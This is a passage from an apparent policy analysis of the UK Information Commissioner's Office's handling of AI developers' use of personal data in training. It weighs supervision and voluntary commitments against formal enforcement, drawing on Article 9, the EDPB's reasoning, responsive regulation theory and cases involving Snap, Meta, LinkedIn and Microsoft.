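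*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the same Harry Potter novel.

Ruth's post probably appears on the web only once, whereas a bestseller appears many times, in whole or in quotation, so a model is far less likely to have memorised the post. The book experiments show that a model's weights can store long texts and that refusals do not reliably prevent the model from reproducing them. They do not measure how often a model reveals a private person's data. The 2021 study is more relevant to that question, but its model was tiny by current standards.

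Regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold only fragments and statistical relationships. The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 took a case-by-case approach. Under that opinion, a developer can call a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could obtain personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

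The ICO takes a position on this question in its October report, having left part of it to further research in 2024, according to DIGIT. The ICO also pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data, according to Poireault, and gave email signatures, passwords and API keys as examples of what they might obtain. An API key is a code that lets one program use another, so extraction is a security problem as well as a privacy one, because anyone with a valid key may be able to break into a system.

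A developer that calls its model anonymous will need tests to support the claim. One method is to plant invented strings, known as canaries, in the training data and then try to extract them from the model. The ICO's general guidance on anonymisation uses a "motivated intruder" test of whether a determined and reasonably competent person could identify someone. For a model, that means testing with deliberate attacks as well as ordinary questions.

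How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps over later use. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can add an output filter later. If it lets anyone download the weights, users can remove any filter, and the company cannot recall the copies. Almond and Hayter did not oppose open release, but they expected developers of open models trained on personal data to consider this loss of control.

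### Special category data

Passing the legitimate interests test is not enough for the boy's epilepsy, because the developer also needs an Article 9 condition. Four of the conditions look the most promising, and each runs into trouble:

| Article 9 condition | Why it does not easily cover the post |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Nobody asked Ruth or her son |
| Data that the person has manifestly made public | Ruth published the diagnosis, and her son did not |
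| Research or statistics | The developer would have to show that training a commercial model is research in the public interest, with suitable safeguards |
| Substantial public interest | UK law lists the qualifying purposes, such as safeguarding and preventing fraud, and training a general model is not among them |

If Ruth had written about her own epilepsy, the second condition might well have applied to her post. The condition would still not cover the whole collection, because people often write about the health, beliefs and sex lives of others, and software cannot easily tell whether a writer had the right to publish that information.

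The ICO left special category data out of its 2024 consultation, but A&O Shearman notes that it was already examining how developers used such data, based on its existing positions. When the ICO published its AI strategy in June 2025, lawyers were still debating which condition could cover special category data that developers collect incidentally, and Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* asked the ICO to clarify the point. The October report addresses how developers can use special category data lawfully, but Jameson heads his discussion of the issue "a known problem without a solution".

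The EDPB has proposed a partial solution, based on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Four people had asked Google to remove search results that linked to sensitive information about them. The court held that the ban on processing special category data also applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to act when someone asked, but did not have to check every page before indexing it.

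The EDPB thinks that similar reasoning can apply to a developer that collects special category data incidentally. As Jameson sets them out, there are four conditions:

- The processing resembles the activity of a search engine.
- The developer did not intend to collect the sensitive data.
- It was genuinely difficult to determine beforehand whether the scraping would capture such data.
- The developer takes measures to prevent the data's dissemination.

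Ruth's post might meet the conditions on intention and foresight if it came from a general parenting forum. But on a support forum for families with epilepsy, almost every post would concern somebody's health, and the developer could have known that in advance. The EDPB's draft separately recommends leaving out websites that structurally contain certain types of data. To meet the condition on dissemination, the developer would need to work on memorisation and output filters.

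The comparison with a search engine is the most doubtful part. A search engine shows people where a page is and can remove a link within minutes of a request, but a developer uses the page to build a product and cannot remove it from the finished weights as easily. The court excused Google from checking in advance partly because it could act afterwards, which is hard for a developer. The EDPB itself requires a case-by-case analysis, and its text is still a draft.

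The accounts of the ICO's October report describe no equivalent route in the UK, but the ICO could take one. The Court of Justice decided *GC and Others* before the Brexit transition ended, so the judgment remains part of the case law that UK courts use to interpret the UK GDPR. In 2023 the court made a stricter ruling in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. UK courts may consider that ruling but need not follow it, so UK law may leave a regulator more room on this point than EU law does.

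Until the position is clearer, a developer can at least show which sources it excluded because they were likely to contain sensitive data, and how well its filters perform. It can also explain which Article 9 condition it relies on and why, though that explanation will be the hardest part to write.

### The difficulties the ICO acknowledged

These problems help explain why the ICO acknowledges that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance. In December 2024 Almond took a firmer tone, writing that there was "no excuse" for developers not to embed data protection by design from the start. The two statements are compatible, because a duty can be difficult to meet and still be binding, but the ICO now accepts that there is a real engineering problem.

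Stan paraphrases the ICO as saying that current practices still make it hard for developers to comply. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO's own wording, which is slightly milder and more technical. In it, the ICO concedes that the difficulty comes from how the industry trains foundation models, rather than from a few careless companies. The ICO also concedes that it cannot resolve the matter alone, since it wants industry and the government to help.

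The ICO's acknowledgement referred to *current* practices and did not concede that compliance is impossible. A developer might still comply by using more licensed data, better filters or a longer gap before training. The ICO did not announce an exemption or suspend any duty, and Poireault reports its warning that it would intervene where organisations "proceed without adequate safeguards". Critics have drawn stronger conclusions from the acknowledgement than its wording supports.

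Technical difficulty also matters more under some rules than others. Data protection by design takes account of the state of the art and the cost of implementation, so a developer can argue that a safeguard does not yet exist or costs too much. The exception to the duty to inform people depends on how much effort informing them would take. Article 9 makes no allowance for difficulty. If none of its conditions covers the boy's diagnosis, the difficulty of filtering it out makes no legal difference.

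The ICO told the government that it was raising "these boundaries of the law". The phrase could mean at least two things: points where the law is unclear, which guidance or a court could settle, or points where the law is clear but does not fit the technology, which only legislation could change. The ICO has not publicly specified which changes, if any, it wants. Raising the question is still a modest shift from 2024, when the ICO saw no need for extensive new legislation.

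The rules on special category data are the most likely to change. Ministers could change them without a new Act, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them add conditions for processing such data through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A new condition could allow incidental collection if developers excluded sensitive sources, filtered the remaining data and tested their models for memorisation. Developers would gain certainty, and the safeguards they have promised would become legal requirements. But Parliament would be approving a practice that people like Ruth never agreed to, after companies had already profited from it. A broad exemption could also concern the European Commission, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK only while it considers UK protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

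The ICO's promised code of practice can explain how the regulator interprets Article 9, but it cannot add a condition to that article.

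## The case for supervision and commitments

Supporters of the ICO's approach see gaps like the one in Article 9 as a reason to negotiate with developers first and fine them only if that fails. A fine punishes one company for what it has already done. Where the law is unclear, the company may contest the fine for years while it continues to train models. Supporters think questions and requests can protect more people sooner than fines can.

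### The reasons of the ICO and the government

In October, Richard Nevinson of the ICO gave the regulator's main reason, saying that AI could greatly benefit society but "that depends on trust and transparency", DIGIT reports. On this view, data protection helps the industry because people are more willing to use a product if they know what happens to their data. The ICO also promised that its approach would remain "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". It would keep working with developers that engaged constructively and intervene where organisations exposed people to "avoidable harm", according to Poireault.

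The argument about trust is stronger for a chatbot's users than for people whose data was used to train it. Users who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, which gives its developer a commercial reason to reassure them. People whose old forum posts are in a training set can't apply that pressure, and may not know that there is anything to distrust.

In their January 2026 letter, ministers Kendall and Kyle called growth "a top priority for the government" and praised regulators for putting it at the heart of their operations. They asked for a plan and an annual progress report, according to the government's summary, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. The ICO must now explain each year how it is helping AI businesses. Large fines against the companies that supply most of the country's AI would be awkward to include in such a report, although the request does not prohibit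 them.

The ICO had already made promises of this kind. In January 2025 it told the government that it wanted to give certainty to businesses investing in AI, which it said could add £47 billion a year to the UK economy, according to JD Supra's *ICO publishes response to Government with regulatory proposals for AI*. It made five commitments:

- a single set of rules for developing and using AI, to become a statutory code of practice
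- cheaper compliance for small and medium-sized businesses
- an "experimentation regime", under which a business could test an idea while exempt from specific requirements for a limited time
- a review of the consent rules for online advertising that protects privacy
- simpler international data transfers

A year later, in a letter of 30 January 2026, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, reported progress on all five to the prime minister, the chancellor and the business secretary. He set out three principles behind the work: clarity about what the law allows, less friction for business, and public trust. He wrote that the code would make the UK "the destination of choice" for developers who want to test ideas before entering the European market. The experimentation regime would need new legislation, so the ICO was by then helping ministers consider relaxing parts of the law it enforces.

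The ICO's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also requires it to have regard to innovation and competition. The duty to "have regard" is weak and would not justify ignoring a breach, but it gives the ICO a lawful reason to prefer the method that costs companies less when two methods protect people equally well.

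Law firms that advise businesses mostly welcomed these plans. Slaughter and May, in *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*, found the regulator's "sustained commitment" to innovation and growth clear. Ward, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon on the ICO's May 2026 plan, concluded that the ICO did not want to slow AI adoption but expected companies to build in compliance from the start. Both firms wrote before October, so they were not judging the ten developers' commitments. Neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business quotes any of the developers on the announcement.

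### Why supervise before fining

An investigation normally concerns one company. The ICO issued eight fines and two enforcement notices across the whole economy in 2025/26, so ten separate cases against AI developers would have used up roughly a year's capacity. Most of the developers would also have had larger legal teams than the ICO. Through the supervision programme, the ICO put similar questions to all of them at once. This may also have made agreement easier, since a developer worries less that publishing more about its training data will help its rivals if they must do the same.

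Supporters also expect supervision to bring changes sooner than enforcement would. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had scraped photographs from the web. More than three years later, a tribunal was still ruling on whether UK data protection law applied to the company. AI developers release new models every few months, so a judgment that took as long would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

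This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of supervision, because many companies do not fight their cases as Clearview did. The ICO's formal investigation of Snap, described below, ended in about 11 months, while the supervision programme took perhaps 16 months to produce its October results. Ten companies in 16 months is still a good rate, but any one of them might have changed just as quickly under investigation.

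Another argument for supervision is that it helps the regulator understand the technology. A regulator cannot judge whether a filter is adequate until it understands what filters can do, and most of the people who know work for developers. Engineers may speak more freely in a meeting than in a witness interview with a lawyer beside them. By questioning ten companies, the ICO can also compare their answers. It may find that one developer already uses a safeguard that another calls impossible, which it might have missed in a single investigation. It can use what it learns in guidance for companies outside the programme.

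Developers choose what to disclose in a voluntary meeting, but since the 2025 Act the ICO can also compel interviews and commission expert reports. Supervision is therefore no longer the only practical way to find out how training works, though it is probably still the cheapest.

The argument from unsettled law is the best of the five for some issues. On special category data, where Jameson sees no solution yet, the ICO would be fining a company for failing to meet a condition that perhaps no developer of a general model can meet. The company could appeal to a tribunal and the ICO might lose, and a higher tribunal's ruling against the ICO would bind it in later cases. It makes sense for the ICO to publish a position first, give companies time to adapt, and then fine those that ignore it.

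The same reasoning does not cover everything the ICO asked for. The duty to tell people about the use of their data is not new or obscure. The ICO said in December 2024 that developers were failing to meet it, and Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* warned clients that poor transparency could lead to enforcement. Anthropic's and Apple's changes both concern documentation, where legal uncertainty is a poor excuse.

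Finally, the ICO keeps all its powers if it starts with supervision and commitments, and its position may improve once its statutory AI code of practice is finished. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the ICO will use the code as its benchmark for good practice. A statutory code does not create new duties, but courts must take it into account where relevant, and a company that departed from it would need to explain why.

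### Responsive regulation

The order of these steps resembles a well-known theory of regulation, set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. They thought regulators should ask when to punish and when to persuade, and had spent too long arguing about which to do.

Their answer is a pyramid. The regulator does most of its work at the wide base, where it persuades. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and at the top it suspends or removes the company's licence to operate. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The ICO's powers run in a similar order from advice to fines, but it has no licence to take away. Its nearest equivalent is an order to stop processing data.

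Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion because companies have mixed motives, and many will obey the law because they think they should or because they value their reputation. A regulator that immediately punishes a company willing to cooperate may turn it into an opponent that hides information and contests every demand. But companies that care only about cost will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore borrowed a strategy from game theory called tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, retaliates if the company cheats, and forgives it if it returns to cooperation.

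It follows that severe powers make mild methods work better. Ayres and Braithwaite called a regulator with such powers a "benign big gun". A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a change would cost a developer *c*, that refusing would lead to formal action with probability *p*, and that formal action would cost it *L*. A company that cares only about money will agree when

*c* < *p* × *L*

A developer with a turnover of £50 billion could be fined at most 4% of that, or £2 billion. If rewriting its privacy documents costs £1 million, even a 0.05% chance of the maximum fine is enough to persuade it to do so. But the ICO's fines have been far smaller. For a fine of £14.47 million, the amount it fined Reddit, the chance would have to be about 7%. If the ICO wanted the developer to retrain a model at a cost of £50 million, even the certainty of a fine like Reddit's would not be enough to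 persuade it.

These figures leave out bad publicity, legal fees and the possibility of an order to stop processing, which could cost far more than a fine. They also exclude any moral reasons a company might have to comply. Still, supervision seems likely to obtain cheap changes much more easily than expensive ones, unless developers believe that the ICO would use its strongest powers.

The ICO's 2025 strategy, as Inside Privacy describes it, follows the pyramid's order, from assurances to expectations to action, but omits another part of the theory, "tripartism". Tripartism gives public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to bring cases themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed it because they worried that a regulator that spends years in friendly discussion with an industry may come to see things as the industry does. Press accounts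 of the October announcement describe no role for public interest groups in agreeing or checking the commitments.

### Snap, Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft

The ICO's evidence that engagement works consists mainly of four cases. Its *What we have achieved so far on AI and biometrics* cites Snap and Meta as examples of direct intervention with developers. The ICO's January 2026 page adds Microsoft and LinkedIn, but gives no dates for the changes and doesn't specify which company made each one. The dates below come from the public history of each case.

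| Company | What the ICO did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | Opened an investigation in June 2023 and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October 2023 | Snap revised its risk assessment; the ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 |
| Meta | Asked it in June 2024 to pause training on UK users' posts | Meta paused on 14 June 2024 and announced on 13 September that it would resume |
| LinkedIn | Raised concerns in September 2024 about training on UK members' data | LinkedIn had suspended training by 20 September 2024 and resumed on 3 November 2025 |
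| Microsoft | Made enquiries in May 2024 about Recall, a Windows feature | Microsoft changed Recall in June 2024 and released it in April 2025 |

Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to Snapchat in early 2023. Many of Snapchat's users are teenagers. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to their data before the launch, and warned that it might order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it did. Snap then produced a more thorough assessment and showed the ICO that it had put suitable safeguards in place. The ICO accepted the new assessment and issued no final notice. The case concerned a product launch, so there was no training to pause, and My AI remained available in the UK throughout.

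Meta planned to train its models on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Users could object, but only through a form that many found hard to use. After the pause, Meta simplified the form and gave people longer to object before training began. It still did not ask for consent, so it trained on the posts of anyone who missed the notice. Meta welcomed the ICO's approach as constructive, but the ICO stressed that it had not approved the processing and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied.

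Supporters see this as how supervision should work. Meta stopped within days of the regulator's request and returned three months later with a better process. It did not resume training in the EU until May 2025, so British businesses could in principle use models trained on British posts several months before their European competitors had an equivalent. People who object to the training itself will find the improvements small.

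Before updating its privacy policy, LinkedIn switched on a default setting that allowed it to train generative AI on members' data. The setting included UK members but excluded those in the EU from the start. The ICO raised concerns, and LinkedIn stopped training its models on UK data within days of the first press reports. RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training* lists what the regulator wanted from companies in this position, including simpler ways to object and plain language about how they use people's data in training. RPC expected LinkedIn to resume training in a "potentially altered form".

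LinkedIn restarted the training after more than 13 months. This time it announced the change about six weeks in advance, so members could opt out before training began, but the setting was still on by default. LinkedIn also says that opting out does not undo past training, so its models may still retain what they learned from UK members before the suspension.

*Microsoft* is the hardest case to assess, because the ICO has not said which product Microsoft changed. The best-known candidate is Recall, which takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for things they saw earlier. The ICO asked Microsoft about Recall's safeguards within days of the product's announcement. Microsoft soon made the feature optional, encrypted the stored screenshots and delayed the release. But security researchers had shown how easily an intruder could read the screenshots, and their findings may have worried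 Microsoft more than the ICO's questions did. Recall stores its screenshots on the user's computer, and Microsoft says it does not train AI on them, so the case reveals little about foundation models.

All four cases began before the ICO set up its supervision programme in 2025, so they are evidence about what the ICO can achieve through direct contact with a company, but only indirect evidence about the programme.

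### The estimate of 18 million beneficiaries

The ICO counted everyone in the UK who uses AI as a beneficiary, and estimated their number at 18 million without giving a source. The estimate matches a 2024 survey by the accountancy firm Deloitte, which found that 36% of people in the UK aged 16 to 75, or about 18 million, had used generative AI. If the ICO used that survey, its figure includes people who had tried a chatbot once, and the data was more than a year old when the ICO published the figure in January 2026.

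A better count would start with UK adults who have public posts on Facebook or Instagram, and with LinkedIn's UK members. Both groups number in the tens of millions, so 18 million could well be too low for the number of people whose data the changes affected. Probably far fewer people gained something definite, such as a successful objection. Meta and LinkedIn must know how many people objected or opted out, and the ICO could ask them.

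The ICO measures its value to business more carefully. Arnold's letter to ministers cites an estimate that the regulator generated about £233 million for UK businesses over five years, or roughly £47 million a year. The estimate also comes from the ICO and covers all its work, but it is at least based on a separate report.

### What persuasion achieved without a threat

Snap is a poor example of persuasion because it had already received a preliminary enforcement notice when it produced the assessment that satisfied the ICO. In that notice, the ICO threatened to take the chatbot away from its British users. The ICO nevertheless lists the case under direct intervention, and puts its orders against Clearview AI and Serco Leisure under enforcement. The ICO had climbed most of the way up Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and came back down when Snap cooperated.

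Meta's pause is more ambiguous. The ICO requested it without announcing any formal step, but Ireland's regulator, which leads on Meta for the EU, also asked for a delay. A week before the pause, the Austrian campaign group noyb had filed complaints in 11 European countries. Meta paused its plans for the EU and the UK on the same day. It might have paused them in the UK if only the ICO had asked, but there is no way to tell from this case.

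Supporters' best evidence is LinkedIn's suspension of data processing. The ICO had announced no investigation or notice, and EU regulators played less of a role because LinkedIn had already excluded EU members. Bad publicity must have helped, and LinkedIn could easily extend an exclusion it already applied elsewhere. Even so, the result was more than most fines achieve. LinkedIn stopped processing people's data within days because the ICO raised concerns, and it kept the suspension in place for over a year.

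No account reports that the ICO individually threatened any of the ten developers involved in October, though all of them knew by then that it was formally investigating xAI. Some may have been planning the changes anyway, because EU law was pushing them towards fuller documentation. Outsiders cannot tell how much the programme added without knowing what each company intended before the ICO contacted it.

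The case for supervision depends on developers believing that the ICO will escalate if they break their promises. Its defenders do not need to show that persuasion works alone. Ayres and Braithwaite never claimed that it did, and the Snap case fits their theory rather well. So far the ICO has not publicly escalated against any of the ten developers, and because it has not published deadlines for the commitments, an outsider could not easily tell when it should.

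## The case for formal enforcement

Critics of the ICO doubt that developers will keep believing in a threat of enforcement that the regulator rarely carries out. They want it to open investigations, decide whether organisations broke the law, and issue enforcement notices or fines where they did.

Hardly anyone has made this case about the October report itself. Most responses came from the trade press, such as Poireault, Burt and SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*, and from lawyers such as Jameson. Heaton (2026), a Sheffield technology adviser, came closest to a reservation in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, which pointed out that the ICO does not regard the work as finished and accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem. By early December it was hard to find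 any response from the campaign groups Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which researches AI and society), academic critics or MPs, though some may exist.

The arguments for enforcement therefore come from older criticism, made between December 2023 and July 2026, which was mostly about public bodies, data breaches and online advertising. Applying them to AI developers requires some inference.

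### Fines, reprimands and investigations

In July 2025, David Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, cited enforcement statistics as evidence of a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation (Erdos, 2025, *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*). The ICO had opened or pursued 43 investigations under the UK GDPR in 2024/25, compared with 285 the year before, and had issued no enforcement notices under that law. Erdos quoted Baroness Young, a former head of the Environment Agency, who told the House of Lords in December 2023 that she would have thought she had "gone to sleep somewhere along the line" if her figures had been like the ICO's.

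The table's figures for the first two years come from Erdos. Those for 2025/26 come from Bishop and colleagues and from *Objective 1*, a chapter of the ICO's annual report.

| Under the UK GDPR | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Total value of fines | £13m | £3.8m | £32.4m |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| Share of reported data breaches that led to an investigation | 6% | 3% | 2% |

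The ICO also issued two enforcement notices in 2025/26. Bishop and colleagues took the year's fines as proof that a regulator "often described as lacking teeth" can impose substantial penalties. They were unsure whether the increase would last, since several investigations may have finished in the same year. The fines on Reddit and Capita made up 88% of the total, and the other six came to about £3.9 million, close to the previous year's total. Including fines for nuisance marketing, the ICO imposed £33.8 million, but more than half of that, £18.3 million, was still under appeal in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

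The same shift towards fewer and larger cases appears in figures by calendar year. Skelly (2026), in *Analysis of Enforcement Action by the ICO in 2025*, found that the number of enforcement actions fell sharply in 2025, while the value of the fines rose significantly. Critics who describe a general collapse are therefore out of date on fines, but they still have a point about how rarely the ICO investigates.

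Erdos compared the ICO's two fines in 2024/25 with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. He also cited 5,898 formal food hygiene actions in the UK in 2023/24. Both comparisons need some care because they involve many more enforcement bodies. Germany has a separate regulator for each state, and local councils carry out most food hygiene enforcement. But the ICO has about 1,000 staff, and Erdos thinks it is probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world. He blames the low level of enforcement on its culture and its leadership's dislike of fines rather than a lack of money.

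The ICO responds that its interventions have the greatest and fastest impact when they clarify the law and help organisations comply. It bases this on "latest evidence and learning", and has promised to publish more of the analysis in 2026/27. The ICO may prove right, but outsiders can't assess its claim until they see the evidence.

### Promises without a deadline or penalty

The ICO has published no deadlines for the developers' commitments and cannot fine a company just for breaking one. An enforcement notice would specify what the developer must do and by when. If the developer ignored the notice, the ICO could fine it up to the higher maximum without having to prove the original breach again.

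Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's performance*, a letter to MPs dated 21 November 2025, argues that Parliament gave the ICO its powers "not to politely hope for the best" but to enforce compliance with binding orders.

Outsiders have already had trouble following the ICO's timetable. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) shows that the regulator spent early 2026 discussing the developers' written answers to its request for information. It expected to finish these discussions early in the financial year that began in April, but did not announce the results until October. The discussions may have ended well before then, but outsiders could not tell.

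An older case also worries campaigners. In June 2019 the ICO reported serious data protection violations in online advertising. Six months later it said the industry's steps had "encouraged" it, and it agreed a set of principles with the trade body, according to ITPro's *ICO faces legal action over 'failure to regulate' adtech industry*. Open Rights Group threatened to sue.

The ICO can reply that it does check whether organisations keep their promises. It carried out 54 audits in 2025/26 and 31 follow-up audits. In the last quarter it followed up 359 recommendations that organisations had accepted at least in part, and found that they had completed 203 and were working on the other 156. The ICO reports this as 100% "completed/in progress", which is accurate but makes progress look better than it was, because 43% were unfinished.

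The ICO's work on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, is a better reply. The ICO brought 979 of the UK's 1,000 most visited websites into compliance and sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 that failed its checks. It had a test it could run on every site, automated monitoring, and a formal step for sites that did not cooperate. This shows that the ICO can hold companies to informal promises. It could answer the objection about AI developers by publishing a similar test for their commitments. Such a test is feasible for privacy notices but much harder for training filters.

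### People whose data developers have already used

The October changes mostly concern what developers will explain or do from now on. Ruth, the mother in the earlier example whose post about her son's epilepsy ended up in a training set, may get a clearer notice, but she gets no apology, deletion or compensation.

A fine would not give her those either, because most of the money goes to the Treasury. The ICO could do more with an enforcement notice, which can order an organisation to erase data. A formal finding that the developer broke the law would also help people who wanted to sue for compensation, although a court would still have to decide each claim itself. The need for a remedy therefore favours investigations and orders over large fines.

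The ICO's best defence is that removing one post from a finished model is difficult, but that does not explain why the ICO could not order deletion from the stored training data.

Ruth could complain to the regulator, but the most serious current dispute about the ICO is over complaints. Data protection complaints rose by 81% in 2025/26, from 42,315 the year before, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. At the end of March 2026 the ICO had 31,321 open cases, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and their average age was 124 days. From January to March it answered 23.2% of complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%.

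In February 2026 the ICO introduced a framework for sorting complaints, mainly by how much harm the person has suffered. Staff look further into the most serious complaints and may record others "for information purposes". If complaints about one organisation pass a threshold, the ICO may examine its practices more broadly. During the consultation, the ICO gave six complaints in two months as an example threshold.

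Jim Killock, the executive director of Open Rights Group, challenged the framework through the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm's letter, *Proposed claim for judicial review* (2026), sets out his case that sorting a complaint is different from investigating it, and that the regulator may decide how far to investigate but not whether to investigate at all. People whose complaints it only records must either pay for a court case or put up with the breach. The letter also cites the ICO's own example of "moderate" harm, in which an employer wrongly tells another company that somebody has a criminal conviction.

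The campaign group Good Law Project joined the challenge. In *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (13 June 2026), it said that UK GDPR was becoming "an optional extra" and threatened legal action if the ICO kept using the system to ignore valid complaints. It also said that the regulator had issued only two fines "last year", but that was the figure for 2024/25. The ICO issued eight in the year to March 2026, though it did not publish that total until July.

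The ICO answered that its initial screening legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly (*UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*) that complaints were at a record high and that the ICO had to focus on those where the risk of harm was greatest and where it could make the biggest difference.

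The practical part of this reply is fairly strong, because the ICO had to handle the extra complaints with only about 4% more staff, 1,050 in all. It ended the year with a surplus of £5.5 million, but it could not have quickly turned that money into trained caseworkers.

The legal part is less certain. In *Delo* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the ICO need not rule on every complaint and has broad discretion over how far to investigate. It also accepted that the ICO may stop handling one person's complaint and use it to inform a wider investigation of an industry. But Killock's lawyers read the judgment as requiring the ICO to do enough work to say whether a breach is *likely*, and merely recording a complaint does not seem to meet that requirement.

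Under the framework, the ICO would probably not rate Ruth's case as high harm, since she published the post herself and cannot show a specific consequence. The ICO might still take an interest, because AI is one of its priorities and a large developer could easily attract six complaints in two months. Her complaint would then inform its supervision of the developer, and she might never learn whether the developer had broken the law in her case.

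### Deterrence and the companies that complied

Suppose one developer pays to license its training data and delays a model while it builds good filters. Its competitor scrapes the web, releases its model early and agrees two years later to rewrite some documents. If neither faces a penalty, the competitor does better, and a third developer would learn that it can put off compliance until the regulator contacts it.

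Twelve of the 81 respondents to the ICO's consultation on complaints made a broader version of this argument, fearing that organisations would give data protection lower priority if they expected less enforcement. At least one cited behavioural economics research suggesting that people respond more to the certainty of enforcement than to its severity. If so, a few fines of £14 million will deter less than many smaller ones, and the ICO has been wrong to move towards fewer, larger fines.

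The ICO said it did not accept that its approach would lead to widespread non-compliance. It argued that concentrating on the most significant cases would strengthen "regulatory certainty" and give organisations a reason to comply. Killock's lawyers asked for the evidence behind this.

The critics' evidence is not strong either. Those who signed the November 2025 letter claimed a "strong correlation" between weak enforcement and a surge in data breaches. They relied mainly on the ICO's policy of largely sparing public bodies from fines, after which the average number of reported breaches rose by 11%. But breach reports can also rise because of more cyber-attacks or better reporting, and comparing figures from before and after the policy cannot separate these causes from the policy's effect. In 2025/26, reported breaches rose by 40%, from 12,412 to 17,431, while the number of ICO fines rose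 from two to eight, which does not show that the fines caused the breaches.

Lawyers' advice gives more direct evidence of how companies respond. Bishop and colleagues told organisations facing a complaint that the ICO's slow handling gives them "a greater window of opportunity" to consider their compliance and fix problems. They added that an organisation that cooperates and promises to improve will probably face only informal action, if any. This advice is sensible, and supporters of supervision would welcome companies using the time to fix problems, but it also means that a company can reasonably plan to wait for a complaint before fixing them.

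The ICO has no obvious reply to the argument about fairness between competitors. It can say that all developers now face the same published expectations, which will help careful companies from now on. It could do more for companies that complied early by publishing what each developer had in place when supervision began, but the accounts of its October report contain no such comparison.

### Continued training despite admitted difficulties

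The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make some data protection duties technically hard to meet, but it has not asked the ten developers to stop training. A critic could conclude that the ICO has noticed a probable breach and let it continue.

The November 2025 letter had already made a similar accusation about online advertising. It said the ICO proposed to treat its duty to promote growth and innovation as grounds to "tolerate non-compliance".

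European case law gives this argument some support. In *Land Hessen*, a 2024 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator that finds a breach must use a corrective power where this is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The regulator may refrain only in exceptional cases, such as when the organisation has already put things right and the breach will not recur. The judgment does not bind UK courts, but they generally follow such rulings unless they have a good reason not to. Erdos adds that, according to the UK GDPR's recitals, regulators should fine organisations for any infringement that is not minor. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

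The ICO can answer that it has not found any of the ten developers in breach of the law, so the duty described in *Land Hessen* does not arise. Killock's lawyers anticipated this kind of answer in the dispute over complaints, arguing that accepting it would let regulators avoid the duty by adopting policies that excuse them from establishing whether a breach occurred. The same objection applies to supervision, because the ICO can question a company for over a year without reaching a finding.

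The ICO's reply is more convincing for some duties than for others. Halting all training over the unsettled rules on special category data would be drastic. But the ICO did not need better technology to investigate the inadequate public notices it had criticised in 2024, and it has not explained why it chose not to. The pauses by Meta and LinkedIn also show that the ICO can ask a company to stop training temporarily without issuing a formal order.

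### Appeals and precedent

When the ICO fines a company or orders it to change, it must publish or at least communicate its reasons, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. A ruling by the Upper Tribunal or a higher court then settles the point for everybody. A commitment produces no ruling, so neither developers nor the people whose data was used for training can test whether the ICO has read the law correctly. If nobody challenges the ICO's expectations, companies may spend years following an interpretation that a court would have rejected as too strict or too lenient.

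The ICO evidently values precedent. In its annual report, it welcomed a February 2026 Court of Appeal ruling on its fine against the retailer DSG because the court had restored a clear interpretation of the duty to keep data secure. It also welcomed a July 2025 tribunal decision that it had followed the correct procedure in fining TikTok.

Those cases also show that formal enforcement can take years. The ICO fined TikTok in April 2023, and the parties were back before the Upper Tribunal in May 2026. But even if a ruling on training came too late for the model in question, it would still apply to that model's successors, because the UK GDPR's rules on lawful basis and sensitive data do not change with each new model.

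The planned statutory code on AI is the ICO's alternative. It can cover many questions at once, but it gives only the regulator's view of the law, and a court can disagree with it. One carefully chosen test case, alongside supervision of the other developers, would probably do more than further guidance to settle whether training can lawfully include data like Ruth's.

### Calls for a parliamentary inquiry

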